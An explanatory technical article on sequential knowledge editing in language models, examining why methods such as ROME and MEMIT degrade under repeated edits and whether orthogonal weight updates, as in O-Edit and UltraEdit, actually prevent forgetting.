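# Orthogonal weight updates and catastrophic forgetting in repeatedly edited neural networks

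## How facts are edited into a network and how repeated editing damages it

Model editing methods, also called knowledge editing methods, change particular facts in a trained language model without retraining it. A model whose training data end in 2023 will keep naming the old officeholder after a later election, and retraining it for every such change is too expensive. An editing method, or editor, computes a matrix and adds it to one or a few of the model's weight matrices. An *edit* is one requested change of behaviour, usually one fact that the model should now state. An *update* is the matrix that the editor adds in one step, and it may carry a single edit or a batch of them. Because facts keep changing, editors have to apply new updates to already edited models, which is called sequential or lifelong editing.

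Some editors ruin a model within a few hundred edits, while others leave it usable after tens of thousands. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 20,000 question-and-answer edits to Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, with 100 edits per update. The model then answered 85% of the edited questions correctly with UltraEdit and 72% with RLEdit, both recent editors, but none with the older editor MEMIT. Ma and colleagues' explanation is that the durable editors produce successive updates that are nearly orthogonal and so interfere little with one another.

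### A weight matrix as a store of keys and values

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. A feed-forward layer has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them, and the editing methods discussed here mostly change the second matrix, $W$. For a given prompt, $W$ takes in a vector $k$, called the *key*, and outputs the vector $Wk$, called the *value*.

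Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated this matrix as a linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s. The matrix maps a key that encodes "Space Needle" to a value that encodes, among other things, that it is in Seattle. All the key-value pairs share the same entries of $W$, rather than having separate cells as in an ordinary lookup table, so changing one pair can disturb the rest.

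They looked there because of an experiment on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran it on 1,000 factual statements with noise added to the subject's name, then restored internal states to their values without the noise to see which ones brought back the right answer. Restoring feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name, had a large effect.

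An edit therefore needs a key for the subject and a value for the new fact. Meng and colleagues obtained the key by placing the subject after each of about 50 short random texts and averaging the vectors that entered $W$. They used gradient descent to find the value, an output vector that makes the model predict the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "[subject] is a".

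### One fact as a rank-one matrix

Suppose $W$ returns $Wk$ for the chosen key and the editor wants $v$. The shortfall is $r = v - Wk$. For any vector $u$ with $u^\top k \neq 0$, the update

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,u^\top}{u^\top k}$$

closes it exactly, since $\Delta k = r$. A column times a row is a matrix of rank one: whatever key comes in, the output can change only along $r$. The choice of $u$ settles how much every *other* key suffers, because a key $k'$ has its output shifted by $r\,(u^\top k')/(u^\top k)$.

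Small numbers make this concrete. Let $W$ be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, let the key be $(1,1)$, and let the desired value be $(3,1)$. The present output is $(1,1)$, so $r = (2,0)$. Taking $u = k$ gives

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + \Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The edited key now returns $(3,1)$, as requested. A key at right angles to it, $(1,-1)$, returns what it did before. But $(1,0)$, which overlaps with the edited key, now returns $(2,0)$ instead of $(1,0)$. If another fact used that key, the edit has damaged that fact.

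The editor of Meng and colleagues, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), picks $u$ so that the stored keys suffer least in total. Stack those keys as the columns of a matrix $K_0$ and let $C = K_0K_0^\top$. The best choice is $u = C^{-1}k$. In the example, suppose that nine stored keys equal $(1,0)$ and one equals $(0,1)$. Then $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, $u = (1/9,\,1)$, and

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 1.8 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

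The edited key still returns $(3,1)$. The outputs for the nine common keys now move by 0.2 each instead of 1, and the rare key's output moves by 1.8. The sum of squared disturbances falls from 10 to 3.6. ROME has moved the damage into a direction that is rare among the stored keys, but has not removed it.

### Many facts in one update

ROME handles one fact at a time and insists on an exact fit. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, gave up exactness in order to write thousands of facts at once. Let $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the new keys and the desired values, and $K_0$ and $V_0$ the old ones. Their editor, MEMIT, looks for the $\Delta$ that minimizes

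$$\|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. In words: fit the new pairs, and disturb the old pairs little.

The solution takes three lines. Assume that pretraining left $W$ as the best linear fit to the old pairs, so that $WK_0K_0^\top = V_0K_0^\top$. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$(W+\Delta)(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top) = V_0K_0^\top + V_1K_1^\top.$$

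Subtract the assumption from this, write $R = V_1 - WK_1$ for the shortfalls of the new pairs, and what remains is

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top\,(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

The inverse shrinks the update along directions in which the old keys have large components. In the example, the first row of $\Delta$ becomes roughly $(0.11,\,0.95)$. The squared disturbance to the old keys drops again, from 3.6 to about 1.0, but the first entry of the edited output reaches only 2.05 instead of 3, so the edit makes about half of the intended change.

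Nobody has the true $K_0$ of a pretrained model, so Meng and colleagues estimated the average of $kk^\top$ from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text and multiplied it by a constant $\lambda$, typically 15,000. Tuning $\lambda$ adjusts the trade-off, since raising it preserved the original behaviour better but made the edits less effective. MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers (six in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters).

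In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) weight each of the two terms separately. As the weight on the new pairs goes to infinity, the fit to those pairs becomes exact, and editors such as ROME are this limiting case.

In sequential editing, each update should also preserve the key-value pairs written by earlier updates, but a $K_0$ estimated from Wikipedia does not contain their keys. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a sequential form of MEMIT that adds $K_pK_p^\top$ inside the bracket, where $K_p$ holds the keys of all earlier edits. Liu and colleagues class the original MEMIT as "history-agnostic" because it has no such term, so its objective does not penalize an update for overwriting earlier ones.

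### What a model can lose, and how researchers measure it

Repeated updates can erase earlier edits and corrupt facts from pretraining that the edits were not meant to change. This loss is called catastrophic forgetting. The updates can also weaken general abilities, such as classifying sentences or producing coherent text. Model collapse is a general breakdown of these abilities, in which the model can no longer write fluently.

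These losses can occur separately. When Meng and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to put 10,000 facts into GPT-J, the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one in 99.4% of cases. But its generation entropy, a measure that falls when text becomes repetitive, dropped from 622 to 294, and they judged that it had completely failed at generating text. When they used MEMIT to insert the same 10,000 facts in one batch, the success rate was 98.9% and the entropy stayed almost unchanged at 620.

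Papers on editing usually report three percentages. *Efficacy* is the share of correct answers on the edited prompts, *generalization* the share on paraphrases of them, and *specificity* the share on unrelated prompts whose answers should not have changed. Depending on the dataset, an answer counts as correct either if it is the model's most probable output or if it is more probable than one particular wrong answer. A badly damaged model scores near zero under the first rule but may score around 50% under the second, which is what guessing would give. Meng and colleagues applied ROME 10,000 times in succession to GPT-J and measured 50.2% efficacy, 50.4% generalization and 50.2% specificity under the second rule, so these scores do not mean that half the facts survived.

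ZsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, uses the strict rule. It consists of questions with true answers, such as "Who was the architect of Villa Kampen?", each paired with a paraphrase and a randomly chosen unrelated fact. Its specificity score measures accuracy on the unrelated facts, not change from the unedited model. The unedited GPT-J scores only 27%, so a score of 26.6% after editing means that accuracy barely fell. Random facts are also a poor test for damage because, as Meng and colleagues pointed out when they introduced ROME, damage is most likely among closely related subjects.

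"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" introduced CounterFact, a benchmark of 21,919 records. Each record requests an edit toward a false statement, to which the model initially assigns a low probability. The edit counts as successful if the model then assigns the false answer a higher probability than the true one, even if the false answer is not its top prediction. One record changes the American football player Percy Snow from a linebacker to a goaltender. Two paraphrases test whether the edit generalizes, and ten prompts about other linebackers test whether it leaves facts about them unchanged.

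Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, built the dataset WikiBigEdit to collect real changes to facts in large numbers. They compared successive snapshots of the public database Wikidata from February to July 2024 and turned the differences into 506,035 question-answer pairs. The dataset includes paraphrases, questions about similar facts that should not change, questions worded in the voice of a persona, such as a pirate or a detective, and questions that chain two edited facts. For example, if the podcast takes its name from the iPod and Apple makes the iPod, the model should be able to name Apple as the manufacturer of the podcast's namesake.

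To test general abilities, researchers mostly use tasks from GLUE, an older collection of language-understanding tests: SST-2 (whether a film review is positive), MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same thing), CoLA (whether a sentence is acceptable English) and one or more tests of whether one statement follows from another. Some add MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The GLUE tasks are easy by current standards, so a steady score on them rules out collapse but is weak evidence against subtler harm.

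### Gradual forgetting, then collapse

Early papers mostly tested an editor on a fresh model for each edit, or on one large batch of edits. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited the same model repeatedly. They drew samples of CounterFact facts, with no subject repeated, and inserted them one at a time into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. During editing, they checked whether the newest edit had worked, how many earlier edits still held, and how well the model did on four GLUE tasks.

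Gupta and colleagues saw two phases with ROME and MEMIT. In the first, which began early, scores on neighbouring facts fell and a slowly growing share of earlier edits stopped working, although ROME's new edits still succeeded almost every time. In the second, the model suddenly lost nearly all earlier edits, new edits stopped working, and GLUE scores fell to zero. In this phase, a GPT-J model edited with ROME repeated "CBS" dozens of times when prompted to complete a sentence about the channel that aired *The Tonight Show*. Gupta and colleagues call this second phase catastrophic forgetting, but most later papers call it model collapse.

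| Editor, one fact per update | Gradual loss | Sudden collapse |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, both models | From early edits | After 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the sample |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | From early edits, about a third of ROME's rate | After about 1,400 edits |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | From early edits | After about 4,000 edits |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight change | Rapid, from the start | None seen |

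Gupta and colleagues attributed both phases to the edited layers drifting away from their original weights. The distance grew slowly during the gradual phase and jumped at the collapse. They proposed that layers learn to work together during training, so a layer that moves far enough produces outputs that the unedited layers cannot use. The timing fits this explanation, but the malfunction could also cause the drift. The update formula contains $R$, the gap between present and desired outputs, and a malfunctioning model can have larger gaps, which lead to larger updates and more drift.

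ROME's collapses are also weak evidence about accumulated damage, because they came from individual bad updates. Gupta and colleagues took the edits at which models had collapsed and applied each one to an unedited model. The model still broke, and its weights moved about 400 times as far as under a normal edit. With MEMIT, the edit that had apparently broken the model did no such harm when applied first, so the earlier edits must have contributed.

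GPT-J broke after about 1,400 successive MEMIT edits but could take 10,000 CounterFact edits in a single MEMIT update, so the number of facts alone cannot be the cause. The single update is computed from all the new keys together, whereas each update $\Delta$ in a sequence is computed without regard to the edits before it. It therefore shifts the output for an earlier key $k$ by $\Delta k$, with no constraint on the size of that shift.

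## What it means for two weight updates to be orthogonal

Over a long sequence, the shifts that later updates cause in the output for an earlier key add up. Suppose that step $j$ writes the value $v_j$ for the key $k_j$, so that $W_jk_j = v_j$. By step $n$ the editor has added $\Delta_{j+1},\dots,\Delta_n$ to the weights, and the same key returns

$$W_nk_j = v_j + \sum_{i=j+1}^{n}\Delta_i k_j .$$

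The sum is the interference with edit $j$. If each product $\Delta_ik_j$ is zero, the layer still returns exactly $v_j$, regardless of the number or size of later updates. This property is *input-side orthogonality*, meaning that every row of each later update is at right angles to the earlier key. The sum could also be zero because nonzero products cancel one another, but the next update could undo the cancellation.

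### How much one edit spills over to another

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out the sum for ROME. A later edit $i$ shifts the output for $k_j$ by

$$p(k_i,k_j)\,(v_i - W_{i-1}k_i), \qquad p(k_i,k_j) = \frac{k_i^\top C^{-1}k_j}{k_i^\top C^{-1}k_i}.$$

The bracketed term is the shortfall that edit $i$ corrects, and $p$ is the fraction of that correction that also applies to $k_j$. The first of 1,000 edits has 999 such terms in its sum and the last has none, so the oldest edits are the most exposed to interference from later edits.

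In the earlier example with nine common keys and one rare one, $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and the edited key is $(1,1)$. For the common key $(1,0)$, $p$ is 0.1, so a correction of 2 to the edited key's output shifts this key's output by 0.2. The key $(1,-1)$ is at right angles to the edited key, yet its $p$ is −0.8 and its output moves by −1.6. To leave an earlier key's output unchanged, the update's input direction, $u = C^{-1}k$, must therefore be at right angles to that key, rather than the new key $k$. An equivalent condition is that the two keys are orthogonal after *whitening*, which means rescaling vectors by the inverse square root of their covariance (here $C^{-1/2}$) so that all directions have equal variance.

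An edit that changes anything has a nonzero shortfall, so its term is zero only when $p = 0$. Hu and colleagues measured $p$ between pieces of knowledge in the GPT-2, Pythia, GPT-J and Llama model families. In every layer they examined, the values had a tall peak at zero and heavy tails, which means that most pairs of keys barely overlap, but strong overlaps are much more common than a bell curve would predict. The peak was sharper in larger models.

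Hu and colleagues attribute the overlaps to superposition, the storage of more features than a network has dimensions. Three neurons can represent three features in perpendicular directions, but with six features, some directions must overlap. They call this the fundamental reason why lifelong editing fails. Their measurements support only the weaker claim that interference is unavoidable for some pairs of facts. How large a shift a model can absorb before its answer changes is a separate question.

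Cai and Cao (2024), in *O-Edit*, measured the shifts. After 1,500 edits, they multiplied each edit's key by the sum of all the other updates and recorded the length of the result. With MEMIT, some lengths were about 2.5 and others were above 10. With their own editor, which steers each update away from the output directions of earlier ones, nearly all were below 2.5. These lengths include more than interference, because the sum also contains updates made before the edit in question, and the editor had already corrected for those by computing the edit's shortfall from the weights at that time.

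### The inner product between two updates

Most papers that call updates orthogonal mean something else. They use the *Frobenius inner product*, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two matrices:

$$\langle A,B\rangle_F = \sum_{a,b}A_{ab}B_{ab}.$$

Dividing it by the lengths of the two matrices, each treated as one long vector, gives a cosine between −1 and 1. Ma and colleagues define interference between two steps as the expected value of this inner product. In their experiments they plot the cosine between each update and the one immediately before it. This measurement is convenient, since it requires only the two updates and no record of earlier keys. (The word has an unrelated use in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), where the editor multiplies the weights by an orthogonal matrix instead of adding an update.)

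For rank-one updates the inner product splits into two factors. Write $\Delta_a = r_au_a^\top$ and $\Delta_b = r_bu_b^\top$, with any scaling absorbed into $u_a$ and $u_b$. Then

$$\langle\Delta_a,\Delta_b\rangle_F = (r_a^\top r_b)\,(u_a^\top u_b).$$

One factor is the overlap of the output directions and the other is the overlap of the input directions. The product is zero if either factor is zero. But the later update changes the output for the earlier key by

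$$\Delta_bk_a = r_b\,(u_b^\top k_a),$$

and the overlap of the output directions does not appear in this expression at all.

### Two orthogonal updates that interfere

Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be perpendicular output directions of length one, and let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be perpendicular input directions of length one. Start from a weight matrix of zeros. The first update is $e_1f_1^\top$, so the input $f_1$ now returns $e_1$. The second update is $e_2f_1^\top$, which adds $e_2$ for the same input. As matrices, the two are

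$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two updates have no nonzero entry in common, so their Frobenius inner product is zero. Yet the second update changes the output for $f_1$ from $e_1$ to $e_1+e_2$, a shift as long as the value that the first update wrote.

If the second update is $e_1f_2^\top$ instead, the inner product is again zero, but $f_1$ still maps to $e_1$. The new update acts only on inputs with a component along $f_2$, and $f_1$ has none. The table gives all four combinations.

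| Second update | Overlap of outputs | Overlap of inputs | Frobenius inner product | Output for $f_1$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e_2f_1^\top$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | $e_1+e_2$ |
| $e_1f_2^\top$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | $e_1$ |
| $e_2f_2^\top$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | $e_1$ |
| $e_1f_1^\top$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | $2e_1$ |

The harmful case is plausible because ROME takes its key from the subject. An edit to the Space Needle's city and an edit to its architect therefore have nearly the same key, even if the two corrections are orthogonal. Gupta and colleagues never repeated a subject in their sequences of edits, so their experiments largely avoided this case.

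Conversely, two updates can have a large inner product and not interfere. When $C$ again has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, an edit to the key $(1,1)$ has the input direction $(1/9,\,1)$. A later edit to the key $(9,-1)$ has the input direction $(1,-1)$, which is orthogonal to $(1,1)$, so it doesn't change the output for that earlier key. Yet if both edits push the output in the same direction, the cosine between the two updates is about −0.62. A Frobenius inner product of zero is thus neither sufficient nor necessary for protecting an earlier edit.

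An update that makes a batch of edits is a sum of rank-one matrices, one per edit, so the inner product of two 100-edit updates is a sum of 10,000 pairwise inner products. Positive and negative terms can cancel, leaving the total near zero even when some pairs of edits overlap strongly.

### What perpendicular outputs do achieve

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, state the factorization and use it to prove that two rank-one updates are Frobenius-orthogonal whenever their corrections $r_a$ and $r_b$ are orthogonal. They conclude that reducing the overlap between corrections is enough to reduce interference between edits. The theorem is correct, but in the counterexample the corrections are orthogonal and the second update still changes the first output.

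Their reasoning makes more sense for the combined size of the updates. The squared size of two updates added together is the sum of their squared sizes plus twice their inner product, which is zero when the updates are orthogonal. A large positive inner product makes the combined change bigger than it would be for orthogonal updates of the same sizes, and this disturbs the rest of the model more. If the inner product is large and negative, the updates partly undo each other.

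To reduce the overlap, Chen and colleagues penalized the sum of the absolute values of each correction's entries, which pushes small entries towards zero. Across 500,000 sampled pairs of corrections, the mean absolute inner product fell from 541 to 251. After 2,000 CounterFact edits with their method, Qwen2.5-7B completed 99.9% of edited prompts with the exact new answer, compared with 92.3% with MEMIT. Its top prediction stayed the same on 70.0% of unrelated prompts, compared with 41.9% with MEMIT.

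These large gains are weak evidence that perpendicular corrections protect *earlier* edits. Chen and colleagues made all 2,000 edits in one batch, so there were no earlier updates to overwrite. They also report inner products rather than cosines. Shorter corrections have smaller inner products and disturb every other key less, even if the angles between them stay the same.

A similar limit applies to Cai and Cao's editor, which also works on output directions. For an earlier key $k$, the squared length of the interference is the sum of the squared lengths of the individual shifts, plus cross-terms between pairs of shifts. Each cross-term contains the factor $r_i^\top r_m$, the overlap between the output directions of two updates. Cai and Cao show that their method drives this factor towards zero, and they attribute their smaller measured shifts, compared with MEMIT's, to this. Removing the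 cross-terms still leaves the individual shifts. If two updates each move an output by a length of 1, the total shift is 2 when they move it in the same direction and 1.41 when they move it at right angles. Removing the cross-terms reduces interference only if they are positive on balance, because shifts in opposite directions would have cancelled.

Perpendicular outputs may still help preserve the first edit. In the counterexample, the output $e_1+e_2$ has the same component along $e_1$ as before, so the model will still give the first answer if its later layers respond only to that component. Whether they do depends on the network and can't be determined from inner products between updates.

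### Why random updates are already nearly orthogonal

Two random updates to a large weight matrix will usually have a cosine close to zero, which would be unusual in two dimensions. If two matrices each have $N$ entries, all randomly +1 or −1, their inner product is a sum of $N$ random signs, which typically has a size of about $\sqrt N$. The product of their lengths is $N$, so the typical cosine is about $1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.1 for 100 entries and shrinks as the matrices grow.

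The matrix that editors change in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B is 4,096 by 14,336, as Cai and Cao note. It has 58.7 million entries, so two random updates have a typical cosine of about 0.00013. The same is true of random rank-one updates, whose cosine is the product of the cosine between their output directions (typically 0.0156 in 4,096 dimensions) and the cosine between their input directions (typically 0.0084 in 14,336 dimensions).

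A measured cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence of any special mechanism, but a cosine that stays away from zero needs an explanation. Ma and colleagues found that cosines between neighbouring updates to GPT-J moved far from zero when they removed *lifelong normalization*, the step in editors such as UltraEdit and RLEdit that centres and rescales gradients with running statistics kept over the whole edit sequence. With the step in place, the cosines stayed close to zero. Suppose that a tenth of each update's squared length lies along one shared direction and the rest is random. The cosine is then 0.1, more than 700 times the chance level. Normalization might only have to remove such a shared direction, because the remaining random parts would already be nearly orthogonal in a space with so many dimensions.

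Real updates differ from random matrices because keys and gradients vary much more in some directions than in others, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller than the number of entries. If the inputs and outputs each effectively varied in 100 directions, the chance level would be 0.01. Both 0.01 and 0.00013 look like zero on a plot. A fair baseline would have to use random pairs of updates with the same covariance as the real ones.

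The tiny chance-level cosine also understates interference. If a random later edit has a key as long as the earlier one, and we ignore the correction by $C$, the share of its change that spills over to the earlier key depends only on the input directions and is typically 0.0084. The Frobenius cosine is typically 0.00013, or 64 times smaller, because it also includes the overlap between outputs, which doesn't affect the size of the spillover. A spillover of less than one percent may be harmless on its own, but a long sequence of edits contains thousands of them.

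### Exact, small and asymptotic orthogonality

Updates are *exactly* orthogonal if their overlap is zero, and some editors enforce this by projection. On the input side, exact protection is possible only until the earlier keys span all 14,336 input dimensions. After that, the only update that leaves all their outputs unchanged is a matrix of zeros. By contrast, a set of updates that are orthogonal only in the Frobenius sense could have as many as 58.7 million members. An editor that has to continue past the input-side limit can only keep the overlaps *small*, below a tolerance that depends on how much disturbance to the model is acceptable.

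*Asymptotic* orthogonality means that the overlap tends to zero as steps accumulate. An overlap of $1/t$ at step $t$ meets this definition, even though it is never zero and is still 0.1 at the tenth step. A constant overlap of 0.0001 does not, despite being small. A result about the limit gives no guarantee for any particular number of edits unless it also states how fast the overlap shrinks.

The theorem of Ma and colleagues is asymptotic in a further restricted sense. For two steps $t$ and $k$ at the same layer, they prove that

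$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle\Delta_t,\Delta_k\rangle_F = \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde s_t^\top\tilde s_k)\,G_{t,k}\big] + o(1).$$

Here $\gamma$ is a constant that sets the size of the updates, and $o(1)$ is a remainder that tends to zero. The vector $\tilde s_t$ is the average normalized direction in which the edits at step $t$ push the output, given their inputs, and $G_{t,k}$ adds up the input-side overlaps between the two batches. The formula thus has the same two factors as the rank-one case.

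Only the remainder vanishes in all cases. The leading term vanishes if the edits at the two steps are unrelated, so that their average directions do not correlate, and Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to such edits. The result also concerns the expected overlap, which is zero even if individual overlaps are 0.5 and −0.5 equally often. The remainder vanishes as *both* steps become late. The proof therefore does not show that the overlap between the first update and the thousandth is close to zero, although the first edits are followed by the most updates.

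### The argument as four premises

Ma and colleagues argue that near-orthogonal updates reduce the forgetting of earlier edits and that bounded updates prevent model collapse. To get from the geometry of the updates to the behaviour of the model, the argument needs four premises:

1. Successive updates become nearly orthogonal in the Frobenius sense.
2. This orthogonality reaches the input side, so that later updates give nearly zero when applied to earlier keys.
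3. The total weight change, meaning the difference between the edited and the original weights, stays small.
4. Protection at an edited layer carries over to the behaviour of the whole model.

The theorem and the cosine plots address only premise 1, which does not imply premise 2, as the counterexample shows. A direct test of premise 2 would multiply later updates by the keys of earlier edits. The plots instead show the cosine between neighbouring updates, which does not involve those keys and leaves out pairs further apart in the sequence.

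Premise 3 covers knowledge for which the editor has no recorded key, including most of what the model learned in pretraining. The output for any key $k$ can move by at most the size of the total weight change times the length of $k$, so a small total change limits the damage for every key. Ma and colleagues prove a bound on the expected squared size of each update, but the total can still grow with the number of edits, because even orthogonal updates add up.

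Keeping the total weight change small is not enough to preserve edits. Cai and Cao made 1,500 CounterFact edits to Mistral-7B with MEMIT and tested four crude ways of shrinking the updates, such as scaling them down or setting random entries to zero. They tuned each method until the total weight change was about the same as with O-Edit+, the stricter version of their editor. The totals then ranged from 355 to 367, compared with 681 for plain MEMIT. With the crude methods, the model gave the new answer for only 18% to 22% of the edits, about the same as MEMIT's 19%, while with O-Edit+ it did so for 61%. The direction of the updates therefore mattered a great deal when their size was about equal. However, O-Edit+ also avoids directions that matter for the model's original knowledge, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of orthogonality between edits.

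Premise 4 can fail even if the other three hold. The interference formula treats $k_j$ as fixed, but most of these editors change several layers. Updating one layer changes the inputs to later layers, so an old edit's prompt may produce a different key at a later edited layer, even though that layer would still return the right value for the old key. Paraphrases pose a similar problem because their keys are close but not identical to the edited key. The premise can also be too conservative, because a model's answer changes only when another answer becomes more probable, so an edit can survive a moderate shift in the layer's output.

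## Editors that force each update to be orthogonal to earlier ones

Some editors enforce orthogonality by *projection*. They subtract from each update the part that lies in protected directions and apply the rest. The technique comes from continual learning, the study of how to train one network on a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. Methods differ in what they project and which directions they protect, and these choices determine whether an earlier key keeps its output.

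### Projection in continual learning

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, allowed a layer's weights to change only in directions at right angles to all the inputs of its earlier training. Let the columns of $A$ be those inputs and let $G$ be the gradient for the new task. The layer then learns from $GP$ instead of $G$, where, in the notation of *Generative Feature Replay with Orthogonal Weight Modification for Continual Learning* (2020),

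$$P = I - A(A^\top A + \alpha I)^{-1}A^\top .$$

As the small constant $\alpha$ goes to zero, so does $PA$, and the new update leaves the outputs for all earlier inputs unchanged. This is input-side orthogonality. When $\alpha$ is positive, the protection is slightly incomplete. For example, if the only earlier input is $(1,1)$ and $\alpha$ is 0.01, about half a percent of that input remains after the projection. The method doesn't need to store old inputs, because a recursive formula updates $P$ as new ones arrive.

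Zeng and colleagues used a pre-trained network to turn photographs into vectors, then trained a classifier on these vectors one category at a time. After 1,000 ImageNet categories, the classifier reached 75.2% accuracy, compared with 78.3% when it learned all the categories together and 4.3% when it learned them in sequence by ordinary gradient descent. The pre-trained network stayed fixed, so the classifier's inputs did not drift during learning. An editor that changes several layers of a language model doesn't have this advantage.

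Exactly protecting the output for an old input also prevents the network from learning a new output for that input. Zeng and colleagues met this problem when they wanted one classifier to answer 40 different questions about the same faces. They added a module that rotates the input vector according to the question, so the same face produces a different input for each question. In model editing, the problem arises when the holder of an office changes twice. The later edit has nearly the same key as the earlier one, so strictly protecting that key would block the later edit.

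In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) treated all the network's weights as one long vector. They projected the gradient of the new task's loss to be orthogonal to the gradients of the network's outputs on earlier examples. They used output gradients because the gradients of the earlier losses are close to zero for examples the network has already learned well.

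In a single linear layer, an update $\Delta$ preserves the output for an earlier key $k$ if it is Frobenius-orthogonal to the gradient of each entry of that output. The gradient of entry $a$ is a matrix with $k^\top$ in row $a$ and zeros elsewhere, so its Frobenius inner product with $\Delta$ is the $a$-th entry of $\Delta k$. If this inner product is zero for every $a$, then $\Delta k = 0$ and the output does not change. Frobenius orthogonality to the earlier *update* does not guarantee this.

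In a deep network, this protection holds only for small steps, because the gradients change as the weights move. Farajtabar and colleagues found that the method worked less well with large learning rates. To save memory, they stored only 200 gradients per task, each for the correct class's output on one example. They tested the method on five tasks that used the same handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. After the fifth task, accuracy on the first was 79.5%, compared with 60.6% for ordinary training and 93.2% for training on all the tasks together. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Abbana Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that the method resists forgetting in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealization in which the output depends linearly on the weights. It also identifies departures from this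 regime as important in practice.

In *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) protected only the main directions of each layer's inputs. After each task, they sampled a layer's inputs and applied a singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the data lies along each. They kept the fewest directions that account for a chosen share of the inputs' squared length, such as 95% or 99%. If the columns of $M$ are these directions and $G$ is the layer's gradient on a later task, they updated the layer using $G - GMM^\top$ instead of $G$.

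Saha and colleagues also measured interference by multiplying the weight change since an early task by that task's inputs. As they raised the share, these products clustered more tightly around zero and the network forgot less. But each task adds directions to $M$ and leaves less room for the next. After five dissimilar image datasets, the projection excluded 78% of the available space. They note that the network can learn nothing new once the space is full.

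Adam-NSCL, on which AlphaEdit builds, keeps updates inside the approximate null space of the earlier inputs. The *null space* is the set of directions in which those inputs have no component, and the method approximates it with the directions that have the smallest singular values. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library and comparison of continual-learning methods, describes the same limitation for Adam-NSCL and gradient projection memory: restricting the updates reduces the network's ability to learn.

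### O-Edit projects away from earlier outputs

Cai and Cao brought projection to sequential fact editing. In their approach, each update should be orthogonal both to the directions of earlier edits and to the directions that the original model uses for its knowledge.

To preserve earlier edits, O-Edit adds up all the updates so far, takes the SVD of the sum, and protects the leading $r$ output directions, where $r$ grows by one with each edit. To preserve the original knowledge, Cai and Cao ran Wikipedia text through the unedited model and summed the gradients of the loss without changing any weights. O-Edit also protects the leading directions of this sum, and protects more of them as the number of edits grows.

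The directions from Wikipedia gradients can conflict with those from the edits. For example, after an edit teaches the model that a country has a new president, the Wikipedia gradients may still contain a direction that supports the old president, and protecting that direction could work against the edit. Cai and Cao therefore remove from the Wikipedia directions whatever overlaps with the edits' directions.

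O-Edit applies the criteria by adding two penalties to the gradient descent that finds the new value $v$, one for each set of protected directions. The penalties grow with the cosine between the protected directions and the update that $v$ would produce. The result is only approximately orthogonal. O-Edit+ instead computes the ordinary update and then projects it. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular protected directions of length one, it applies

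$$\Delta' = \Delta - UU^\top\Delta .$$

Cai and Cao took the idea of protected gradient directions from Saha and colleagues, but they project on the other side of the matrix. Gradient projection memory uses $MM^\top$ on the right of the gradient to remove *input* directions, which protects earlier inputs. O-Edit+ uses $UU^\top$ on the left to remove *output* directions. An earlier key can still activate the new update, but the output then moves in a direction that earlier edits did not use.

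Projection on the output side also weakens the new edit. If the full update gives $\Delta k = r$, the projected update gives only $r - UU^\top r$. A layer of Mistral-7B has 4,096 output directions, so a method that protects at least one more direction with every edit runs out by the 4,096th edit.

The table shows their CounterFact results with one edit per update. An edit counts as successful only if the new answer is the model's top prediction. The last column is the share of unrelated prompts on which the top prediction stayed the same.

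| Model and number of edits | Editor | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 200 | MEMIT | 93% | 67% | 41% |
| | O-Edit | 93% | 55% | 65% |
| | O-Edit+ | 89% | 61% | 78% |
| Mistral-7B, 1,500 | MEMIT | 19% | 6% | 5% |
| | O-Edit | 51% | 33% | 18% |
| | O-Edit+ | 61% | 42% | 53% |
| Llama-3-8B, 1,500 | MEMIT | 18% | 6% | 5% |
| | O-Edit | 55% | 40% | 27% |
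| | O-Edit+ | 79% | 44% | 28% |
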